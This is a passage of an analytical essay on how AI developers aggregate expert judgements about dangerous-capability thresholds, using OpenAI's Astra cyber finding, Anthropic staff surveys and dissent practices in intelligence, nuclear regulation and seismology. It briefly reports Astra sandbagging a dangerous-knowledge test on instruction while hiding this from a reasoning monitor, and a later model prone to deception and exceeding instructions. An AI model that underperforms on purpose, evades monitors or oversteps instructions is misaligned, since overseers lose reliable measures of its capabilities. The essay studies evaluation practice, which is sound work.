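Chance may also have played a part. If Astra could solve one in five challenges in the hardest class, and its results on them were independent, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time.

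The two sets of results also measure different things. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can defeat some hardened systems, while Irregular's give an idea of how often it succeeds across many targets. OpenAI's results can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the company mentions "several" assessments but describes only two, and two successes out of two would mean something quite different from two out of ten. One success can outweigh many failures in deciding whether a model can do something at all, but this threshold also requires that it can do so in "many" systems.

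When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. This result also makes a failure in Irregular's tests somewhat weaker evidence that Astra lacks the ability, though it doesn't show that Astra held back in those tests, where nobody asked it to.

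### How OpenAI weighed the results

OpenAI hasn't explained how it weighed Irregular's failures against its own successes. *Path to Astra* cites only the company's own tests. In the system card, OpenAI includes both sets of results and concludes that Astra meets the threshold "based on our evaluations". Its account of the cyber finding doesn't mention a vote, a probability or a disagreement among the experts.

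The omission matters because the answer depends heavily on how much weight the failures get. Suppose an expert puts the chance that Astra crosses the threshold at 0.90 after seeing OpenAI's tests, then learns that it failed against every fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. She thinks a model below the threshold would fail this way 95% of the time. If she thinks a model above it would also fail half the time, because the conditions were so restrictive, her estimate falls only to 0.83. If she thinks a model above it would fail just 5% of the time, her estimate falls to 0.32. Two experts could therefore agree about every result and still reach estimates as different as 0.83 and 0.32. OpenAI could have shown in a few sentences which view was closer to its own.

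The wording of the threshold also left room for judgement. A model can reach Critical by producing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's explanation of its finding follows the first route. According to Politis' *OpenAI's New Astra Model Triggers Tougher Safety Measures*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, told reporters that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

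That is easier to satisfy than the original. It leaves out the levels of severity, and "well-protected" could cover more systems than "hardened" and "critical" do. The change from "without human intervention" also makes it easier to count the browser test, in which experts noticed a problem and gave Astra a second task. A strict reader might call that an intervention, but nobody guided each step. OpenAI may well have read its threshold sensibly, but an expert who insisted on the exact words could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra did not meet it.

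Indicative thresholds were meant to limit this kind of freedom, because OpenAI has to choose them before it sees the scores. The system card gives a threshold for each biology test, such as 36.4% on a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, where Astra scored 48.44%. Its written account of the cyber tests gives none. The cyber finding therefore relied more on judgement than the biology finding did, although the evidence for it was arguably more direct.

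OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for that level, once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. But two of those three tests may be saturated, and OpenAI adds that studies of real laboratory work might change its conclusion. In the card's summary, however, OpenAI writes that Astra "reaches" this level, the same word it uses for a level it believes Astra has reached. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell that the biology finding is a precaution.

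### Commercial interest and accountability

Leaders who decide whether to release a model also stand to gain from releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had just slowed some of its work, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. A company that waits while its rival goes ahead may lose customers and investors.

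OpenAI's framework allows for this pressure by letting the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit OpenAI, but the people who judge whether it has met them would benefit from the lower requirements.

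The advice may not be fully independent either. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group's members from among company leaders for a year at a time, so a member who keeps recommending delay could lose their seat. Consulting outside experts is optional.

The structure behind the group is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before the share sale. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects. That arrangement could work well, but a leader who is supposed to weigh all the advice needs someone to bring it together.

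OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that it doesn't always put the launch first. It published an uncomfortable assessment within a day, delayed parts of the work and then settled on the more restrictive of two defensible findings. A Critical label isn't purely a disadvantage, though, because it also advertises how strong a model is. Later that September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company in its headline as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

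Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be making it. Good decisions don't answer this objection, because a procedure that depends on the restraint of whoever is in charge gives no assurance about the next person, or about the same person when the company's finances are worse.

Defenders of the procedure can reply that someone has to decide, and that it should be someone who can lose their job over it. If the decision came from averaging the experts' estimates, there would be nobody to question or dismiss. A committee whose members share the blame may be almost as hard to hold to account, and if it had to agree before the company acted, one member could block a safeguard as easily as a release. OpenAI also decided quickly in August, reaching its preliminary conclusion within days of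 the test results behind it. Moving the decision to a government would remove the commercial interest, but an official would still have to weigh OpenAI's successes against Irregular's failures and decide what counts as "many".

This reply makes a persuasive case for having a decision-maker, but accountability also requires that others can see who decided and why. OpenAI says its "leadership" judged the safeguards sufficient for the release. Under the framework, that means the chief executive or a delegate, but OpenAI doesn't name the person. To judge whether the decision was good, a board would need the experts' separate estimates, the leader's own estimate and the cut-off, all written down before the release. Without these records, it could judge the leader only by the outcome, and it couldn't distinguish a reckless release that happened to cause no harm from a careful one.

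Companies could also let a chief executive overrule the advisory group immediately to restrict a model, but require the board's approval before the chief executive overrules the group to release one. OpenAI's board can reverse either decision afterwards. A later reversal works well enough for an unnecessary delay, but withdrawing a model doesn't undo the attacks that people have already carried out with it.

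## Letting a minority alarm trigger caution

A *minority alarm* is a judgement by one or a few experts, against most of the panel, that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's leaders can give such a judgement whatever weight they like. A company could instead commit in advance to respond to every minority alarm with some form of caution, such as a short delay while other people check the claim. On the invented panel, the fifth expert's 0.90 would then delay the release, although the other four gave 0.20 or less.

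The main argument for letting a minority alarm trigger caution is that the minority may have better evidence. The fifth expert may have watched the model do something that the others tried and failed to make it do, and averaging gives those two experiences equal weight. Another argument is that a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but that isn't enough by itself, because a company that believes it can set a low cut-off for action. With a cut-off of 0.10, the company would restrict the model based on the panel's average of 0.27, without giving anyone's alarm special treatment.

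### Why one success can outweigh many failures

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can break into a fully patched browser, but an expert who wants to show that it can't would have to rule out every reasonable way of getting it to do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers brought out its best performance. With more training or better tools, a model may succeed at tasks it failed before.

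*Elicitation* is the work of getting the best out of a model. Anthropic saw how much it matters when it asked its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. The best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one, so the model fell just short of the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold and passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental one.

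*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, treats any claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration. Four experts who report that a model failed have shown that it failed with their tools and in the number of attempts they made. Anthropic allows for this on the Cybench benchmark by counting a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving a challenge under that rule, but an expert who tried three times would see no successes 73% of the time.

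Suppose a company starts with a probability of 0.20 that a model has crossed its threshold, and five teams test the model independently. If the model has crossed, each team has a 20% chance of demonstrating the capability. If it hasn't, each team has a 1% chance of reporting a success by mistake. After four teams fail, the estimate falls only to 0.10. When the fifth team succeeds, it rises to 0.68. If real successes can be repeated 90% of the time and mistaken ones 5% of the time, a successful repeat raises the estimate to 0.97, even though the teams would still vote four to one that the model had not crossed.

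One success is not always enough, because a threshold may require success against many systems, as in the Astra case. The success must also be within an attacker's reach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that testers put about as much effort into eliciting a model's capabilities as a motivated bad actor would. A company would learn little about what ordinary criminals could do from a success that took a world-class specialist a year of work.

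The majority can also strengthen its case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks a cyber capability. The developer should document its elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. It can also train the model further on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, though this can still miss some abilities. Four experts who base their judgment on this kind of evidence deserve far more weight than four who each ran a standard benchmark once.

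### What an alarm can rest on

A company that hears only "0.90" doesn't know how much caution the alarm deserves. It should ask what the figure rests on.

| Basis of the alarm | Invented example | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | "The model broke into this fully patched browser, and here are the logs." | Temporary limits at once, and more weight than the majority if others reproduce it |
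| Private evidence | "It broke into a client's system that I can't name." | Brief limits until someone the company trusts has seen the evidence |
| A different reading of shared evidence | "Three systems out of ten counts as many." | One expert's ordinary share of the verdict |
| General worry | "Models like this are becoming dangerous." | No more than her figure already has in the average |

Two delayed releases illustrate the difference between a demonstration and a general worry. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as a general precaution, and that the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 over a specific concern, that the model could give attackers zero-day exploits for every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz thinks the worry about GPT-2 was reasonable at the time,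 and it may have been, but only the concern about Mythos was specific enough for other people to test.

Private evidence is harder to weigh, since an expert may have a good reason for secrecy. If she describes an unrepaired flaw in public, attackers can use it. She can instead publish a hash of her description, which is a short string computed from the text, and release the text once the flaw is fixed. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that she hasn't altered the description. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay cited Anthropic's use of such hashes as one reason to believe its statements about Mythos Preview. But a hash shows only that the text existed on a certain date, and the flaw it describes might not be real. It is quicker to have one trusted colleague look at the evidence in confidence.

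An expert who raises an alarm deserves the chance to make her case in confidence, since majorities rely on private evidence too. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that human researchers, not AI, were responsible for a recent jump in its models' abilities. It called this its most direct evidence but also the part it could least substantiate in public, and it gave outside reviewers more detail.

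An alarm that comes from a different reading of shared evidence needs no further test, only a ruling from whoever wrote the threshold.

A general worry can become useful if the expert explains how the harm would come about. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, able to take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). He objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. These questions are worth asking any expert who raises an alarm without a demonstration. If she can answer them, the company can test her explanation, and if she can't,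 her figure still counts in the average.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the fifth expert says that the model once broke into a fully patched browser. A company could handle her claim as follows.

1. She writes down which version of the model she used, what tools and instructions she gave it, how many attempts she made, and what help a person provided. She also states which words of the threshold she thinks the result meets, and hands over the logs.
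2. The organisers ask her what result would change her mind, and ask the other four the same. They do so before anyone runs another test, so that neither side can easily explain the result away.
3. People who weren't involved in her test, and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, repeat it with her exact set-up. They then try a browser flaw that became public after the model's training, in case the model had memorised the first one.
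4. In the meantime, the company limits the abilities that the alarm concerns. It might block exploit-writing for the general public while vetted defenders keep their access.
5. The company sets a date on which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

The third step can fail if the team makes too few attempts. Suppose the expert succeeded once in 30 attempts, and the model's true success rate is one in 30. A second team that makes 30 attempts has a 36% chance of failing every time, and in that case the company will wrongly conclude that the expert made a mistake. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 3%. The organisers should therefore agree on the number of attempts when they ask what would change people's minds.

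The delay needs an end date because testers can always ask for another week. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, there is always some further way to elicit better performance from a model. How long the delay lasts should depend on the stakes. If missing a real threshold crossing would do as much harm as 50 weeks of delay, and the company gives the dissenting expert a 10% chance of being right, then a check that would settle the matter is worth a delay of up to five weeks.

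### Anthropic's staff surveys

The closest published case of a developer following up on minority answers concerns AI research, not cyber. A model would cross one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. As its automated tests saturated, Anthropic began asking staff whether each new model could do this. The survey results for three models are below.

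| Model | Staff surveyed | Said it already could | Expected it within three months, with better tools | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 | Not reported | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 3 said this was likely | All five of these people |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 gave it a 50% chance | None |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed some of the model's heaviest users. For Opus 4.6, it also deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure teams, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

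Anthropic contacted the five people who had given the higher answers for Opus 4.6. It had good reason to, because several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the summary at the front of the system card, Anthropic writes that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. The next paragraph adds that some respondents thought the model could already do so with powerful enough tools. Someone who read only the first statement wouldn't know that five of the 16 had initially answered otherwise.

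METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) later examined the survey and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different." METR proposed a more accurate summary: one participant did not directly answer, and the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

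METR had an equally serious complaint about that last figure. The lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as 16 who put it at zero, although most companies would treat those two situations very differently. METR recommended that Anthropic add an option such as "below 1%" or let people write any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, and for more neutral wording because the form had asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

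METR considered the one-sided follow-up a minor issue, but warned that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges.

Following up only with people who gave alarming answers can lower the number of alarms but never raise it, even when nobody pressures them to change their answers. Suppose one in five people misread the question, whichever answer they gave. If Anthropic had questioned everyone, about one of the five higher answers would have come down and about two of the 11 lower answers would have gone up, leaving six people who thought the model could do the job now or soon. Questioning only the five would have left four. It would take little extra work to ask everyone the same questions, or at least to ask an equal number of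 people who gave reassuring answers.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to go ahead with the release once its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though he thought every other developer's system was worse. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as METR's own tests and months of public use without any sign of the feared ability. METR published its review in May 2026, three months after the release, which was too late to inform the decision.

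The five answers made limited practical difference. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every stronger model, to the standard required if a model crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 also already had the security protections the threshold required. Anthropic therefore took most of the precautions without settling whether the alarm was correct. This is a sensible way to handle a minority alarm when the precautions impose little burden, but it wouldn't work for a cyber threshold that required withholding the model.

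For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suspected that the higher answers would again come down after a clarifying conversation, but it didn't hold one. It reported that the survey results were consistent with the model falling short of an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz replied that ruling the ability out required results inconsistent with the model having it, and that these results fitted either possibility. Anthropic based its decision more on its extensive daily use of the model and its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement than on the survey.

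Anthropic handled another set of claims about Mythos Preview better. In the first weeks of use, employees claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different than it first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Unlike the Opus 4.6 conversations, which dealt with people's opinions, these checks examined what the model had done. But Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had concentrated on claims that the model had done something impressive.

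Anthropic reports no staff vote on this threshold for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, or for Mythos 5.1. It drew its examples of Mythos 5's failures from 886 everyday uses. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. Minority alarms are worth hearing because such limits are hard to establish.

### The case against letting one expert stop a release

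With enough experts, someone will nearly always object. If each of 20 experts had an independent 10% chance of wrongly raising the alarm, at least one would do so 88% of the time. Anthropic's surveys suggest this is realistic. Two of 16 people said Opus 4.6 could already do an entry-level researcher's job, and one of 18 said the same of Mythos Preview. A rule that let any one respondent stop a release would have stopped both models, even though METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

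Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a more general problem. When several people who all want what is best for the group can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on her own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best, because it needs only one person who overrates it. Letting any expert stop a release creates the same problem in reverse. The most pessimistic expert decides, so the company holds models back more often than is best, even if every expert is sincere.

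*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. Suppose a model can break into 20 of 100 hardened systems, and experts' estimates are normally distributed around 20 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of five estimates will average about 32, and the highest of 20 about 39. If the threshold were 30 systems, a company that acted on the highest estimate would usually restrict this model by mistake. Adding more experts of the same quality would make that mistake more likely.

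Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Under it, an expert on a threshold panel whose estimate was far above the others' would treat their disagreement as evidence that she had made a mistake.

False alarms also harm defenders. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4.6, it admitted that they might "create friction for legitimate research and some types of defensive work". A sudden loss of access could do more damage, since a team may be halfway through repairing flaws that the model has found. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to both of those models on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive. That was a government decision, not a minority alarm, but losing access suddenly harms defenders whatever the cause.

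Alarms can also lose credibility. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when they should have been strengthening their systems. If only one of a company's last ten alarms proved right, its staff might reasonably give the next one a 10% chance of being right. A company with a cut-off of 15% would then ignore it.

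### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of minority alarms can point out that the majority's votes may not be independent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a hypothetical population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. Anyone who disagrees looks like a lone dissenter, even if the other 10% reached their views independently. Similarly, four experts who all rely on one failed test have contributed only one piece of evidence. This is a good reason not to decide by counting votes, but it applies to alarms too, because three experts who all trust the same faulty demonstration have also contributed only one piece of evidence. The company has to trace the source of each view, whichever side it supports.

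Keeping a separate record for each basis of alarm remedies the loss of credibility fairly well. Nine general worries that came to nothing are no reason to doubt an expert with a working exploit. The harm to defenders is harder to avoid. Vetted users can keep their access during a check, but many maintainers of important software are unvetted volunteers.

The most important reply is that an alarm should lead to a check and temporary limits, not a veto. This answers most of the objection about numbers, because a mistaken expert then sets the company back a few weeks instead of blocking the release. It also fits the principle of conformity reasonably well. An expert with no evidence that the others lack should usually defer to them, but one with a demonstration should ask them to repeat it. These delays add up if almost every model triggers an alarm, so the company needs to reserve automatic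 limits for demonstrations and for private evidence that a trusted person can inspect within days.

This reply also leaves the final decision open, because a minority alarm only triggers a closer look. When the date arrives, the company still needs an average, a vote or a leader to turn the revised views into a verdict. It also has to decide in advance what happens if the check is inconclusive. If the limits stay until someone disproves the claim, the expert has a veto after all, because nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. If the limits expire regardless, people who want the launch can run a half-hearted check and wait for the date. A workable compromise is to let the limits expire on the date only if the second team has made the agreed number of attempts with the agreed tools and handed over its logs.

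## Publishing dissent alongside the verdict

Experts may still disagree after a company has carefully checked an alarm. The company has to act on one verdict, but it can publish the disagreement as well. For the invented panel, it could report all five probabilities, explain what the expert at 0.90 saw, and then announce its decision.

Publishing dissent lets a board, a regulator or a later panel see what the experts disputed and check the decision against those disputes. It doesn't replace an aggregation rule, because someone still has to decide whether to release the model. US intelligence agencies, the US nuclear regulator and earthquake researchers have all recorded expert disagreement for decades, with mixed results.

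### The aluminium tubes

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees can state its view in the text under its own name. In October 2002, the agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war.

Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They based much of their case on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed leading centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for something else, but agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" for a full nuclear weapons programme and thought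 the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets.

This was a good dissent in most respects. It identified the disputed claim and gave reasons others could check, such as the match between the tubes and those Iraq had already used in rockets. But it had little effect on the decision. The unclassified version, published a few days later, stated that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers couldn't tell that "some" included the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. Members of Congress could read the classified text, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary.

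International inspectors could also test the dispute. They returned to Iraq, examined the tubes and the rocket programme, and reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of any use except rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. US investigators reached much the same conclusion about the tubes after the war.

This case shows that a developer needs to include any dissent in the summary, along with the dissenter's relevant expertise, because many people read only the summary. The developer also needs to require someone to reconsider the decision when new evidence settles the dispute. The intelligence agencies later changed their general practice. Standards issued in 2007 required analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

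### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has one procedure for objecting to a draft and another for objecting to an established position.

An employee who is asked to approve a draft can file a *non-concurrence*, a written explanation of why she won't. Managers must answer it in writing, and the person who signs the final document sees both the objection and the answer before deciding. This is a large advantage over a complaint made later.

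An employee can challenge a position the agency already holds by filing a *differing professional opinion*. A panel, usually of three colleagues, reviews it, and the employee can suggest one member. A senior manager then decides the case, and the employee can appeal. If the employee agrees, the agency can publish the file after removing sensitive information.

Three cases give an idea of what these procedures can achieve:

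- **The AP1000 reactor.** In 2010, the structural engineer John Ma refused to concur with a favourable safety review of this new design. He argued that part of the building that shields the reactor was too brittle. The agency considered his objection and certified the design in 2011.
- **Diablo Canyon.** Michael Peck, a former inspector at this Californian plant, argued in 2013 that it should shut down until its owner proved that equipment could survive shaking from nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and his appeal, and published the file in 2014, after the press had reported on it.
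- **Steam generator tubes.** Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, raised concerns in the early 1990s about cracks in these tubes, which keep radioactive water apart from clean steam. An advisory committee found in 2001 that some of his concerns had merit, and the agency added work on them to its research plans.

A dissenter can be wrong and still deserve an answer, so none of this shows that the procedures failed. But Hopenfeld's case took about ten years, and an AI developer may have only days. For a threshold determination, the non-concurrence is the better model, with a short deadline for the written answer. The slower procedure could still be useful after release, when an employee thinks new evidence has undermined an earlier finding.

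### The centre, body and range

Earthquake researchers went further and made disagreement part of the result. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates were fairly close, but their means were far apart, partly because one expert on ground shaking in one of the studies gave much higher figures than the others, which raised that study's mean.

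In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, led by Robert Budnitz, proposed that a study should represent what later guidance calls the *centre, body and range* of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the extremes that a competent specialist could defend.

In a typical large study, a team first collects the data and invites supporters of each theory to argue for it and answer questions at workshops. The team members must then evaluate the theories impartially, even if they favour one themselves. They arrange the open questions in a *logic tree*, where each branch is a possible answer, weighted by how well the evidence supports it. A separate review panel follows the whole process and can object if the team has ignored a defensible view.

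A cyber panel could use the same method. Suppose its members disagree about whether better tools would greatly improve the model's results and whether success in tests would carry over to defended systems. In the invented table below, "yes" has a weight of 0.3 on the first question and 0.4 on the second.

| Better tools help greatly | Success carries over | Weight | Probability of a crossing | Contribution to the mean |
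|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| No | Yes | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| No | No | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 |

The contributions add up to 0.24, and 45% of that comes from the first row, which has a weight of only 12%. The tree also shows that better tools are the next thing to test, because the panel's estimate would rise to 0.54 if it learned that they help greatly and fall to 0.11 if it learned that they don't. A company with an action cut-off of 0.30 would therefore gain a lot from a few days of work on the tools.

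The method changed regulation after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told American plants to recalculate their earthquake hazards. Plants in the west had to use the method, and those elsewhere could use a shared model built the same way. Diablo Canyon's owner submitted its study in 2015, so the plant's hazard was examined more fully after the agency had rejected Peck's demand for a shutdown.

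People may not accept even a fair picture of the disagreement. An especially thorough Swiss study, finished in 2004, put the hazard at the country's nuclear plants higher than earlier work had. Plant operators objected, and a follow-up project ran until 2013. Studies on this scale are far too slow for a model release, but a developer could build the tree in advance and update its weights and probabilities for each new model.

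### What outside assessors may publish

An AI company's own experts usually can't publish a dissent without permission, so published dissent depends heavily on outside assessors. Their rights to publish have grown quickly from a low starting point. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results. Anthropic could similarly have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the three METR researchers who wrote the review changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, though, because readers can't know what an assessor left out to avoid it.

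Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes) reports that it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

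On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic's AI research had become. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

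A reader therefore knows roughly where the gaps are but can't check what is in them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also reports that METR's team was not unanimous. Most members thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. That range is useful, but a reader would learn more from the separate estimates and the reasons for them.

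METR also published a disagreement over a threshold that day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Brinsa describes how Anthropic left some of its own doubt out of the public version of its August report. That version stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was 1.97.

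If an outside reader had not seen both versions, the public would have had only the firmer one. But the correction came about three months after the report, too late to affect any decision the company had based on it.

An assessor can also change a report before the final version is published. METR first concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its argument about automated research. After learning what Anthropic planned to change, METR wrote an updated review. It then published both reviews and an account of the differences, so anyone can compare the original objection with the answer to it.

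OpenAI has moved in the same direction more cautiously. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which would give it time to fix a problem before an assessor makes it public. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay is reasonable while a company repairs a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the finding may be worthless once the model is released.

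The projects are narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo Research have four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls one of Apollo's rights "meta-transparency", the freedom to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By 4 December, Apollo had used this freedom to disclose that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

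That disclosure is valuable, since readers could otherwise assume that Apollo found nothing because there was nothing to find. But it doesn't make up for the missing access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that they lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

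Assessors also depend on the companies' goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies affected its work, including which redactions it contested. These new publication rights also mostly concern alignment and automated research. OpenAI itself published Irregular's failures against the hardest targets, which complicated the finding on Astra, in its system card.

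### Whether the law requires a record of disagreement

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 expressly requires a developer to record that its experts disagreed.

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For its most capable models, a company that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. The report must explain how the company made the decision, whether outsiders contributed, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. The company must also include any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The regulator should therefore see a dissent in an outside report, but may not see one by a member of staff. The public might see neither, because the code requires companies to publish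 only a summary, and only where that is necessary to reduce risk.

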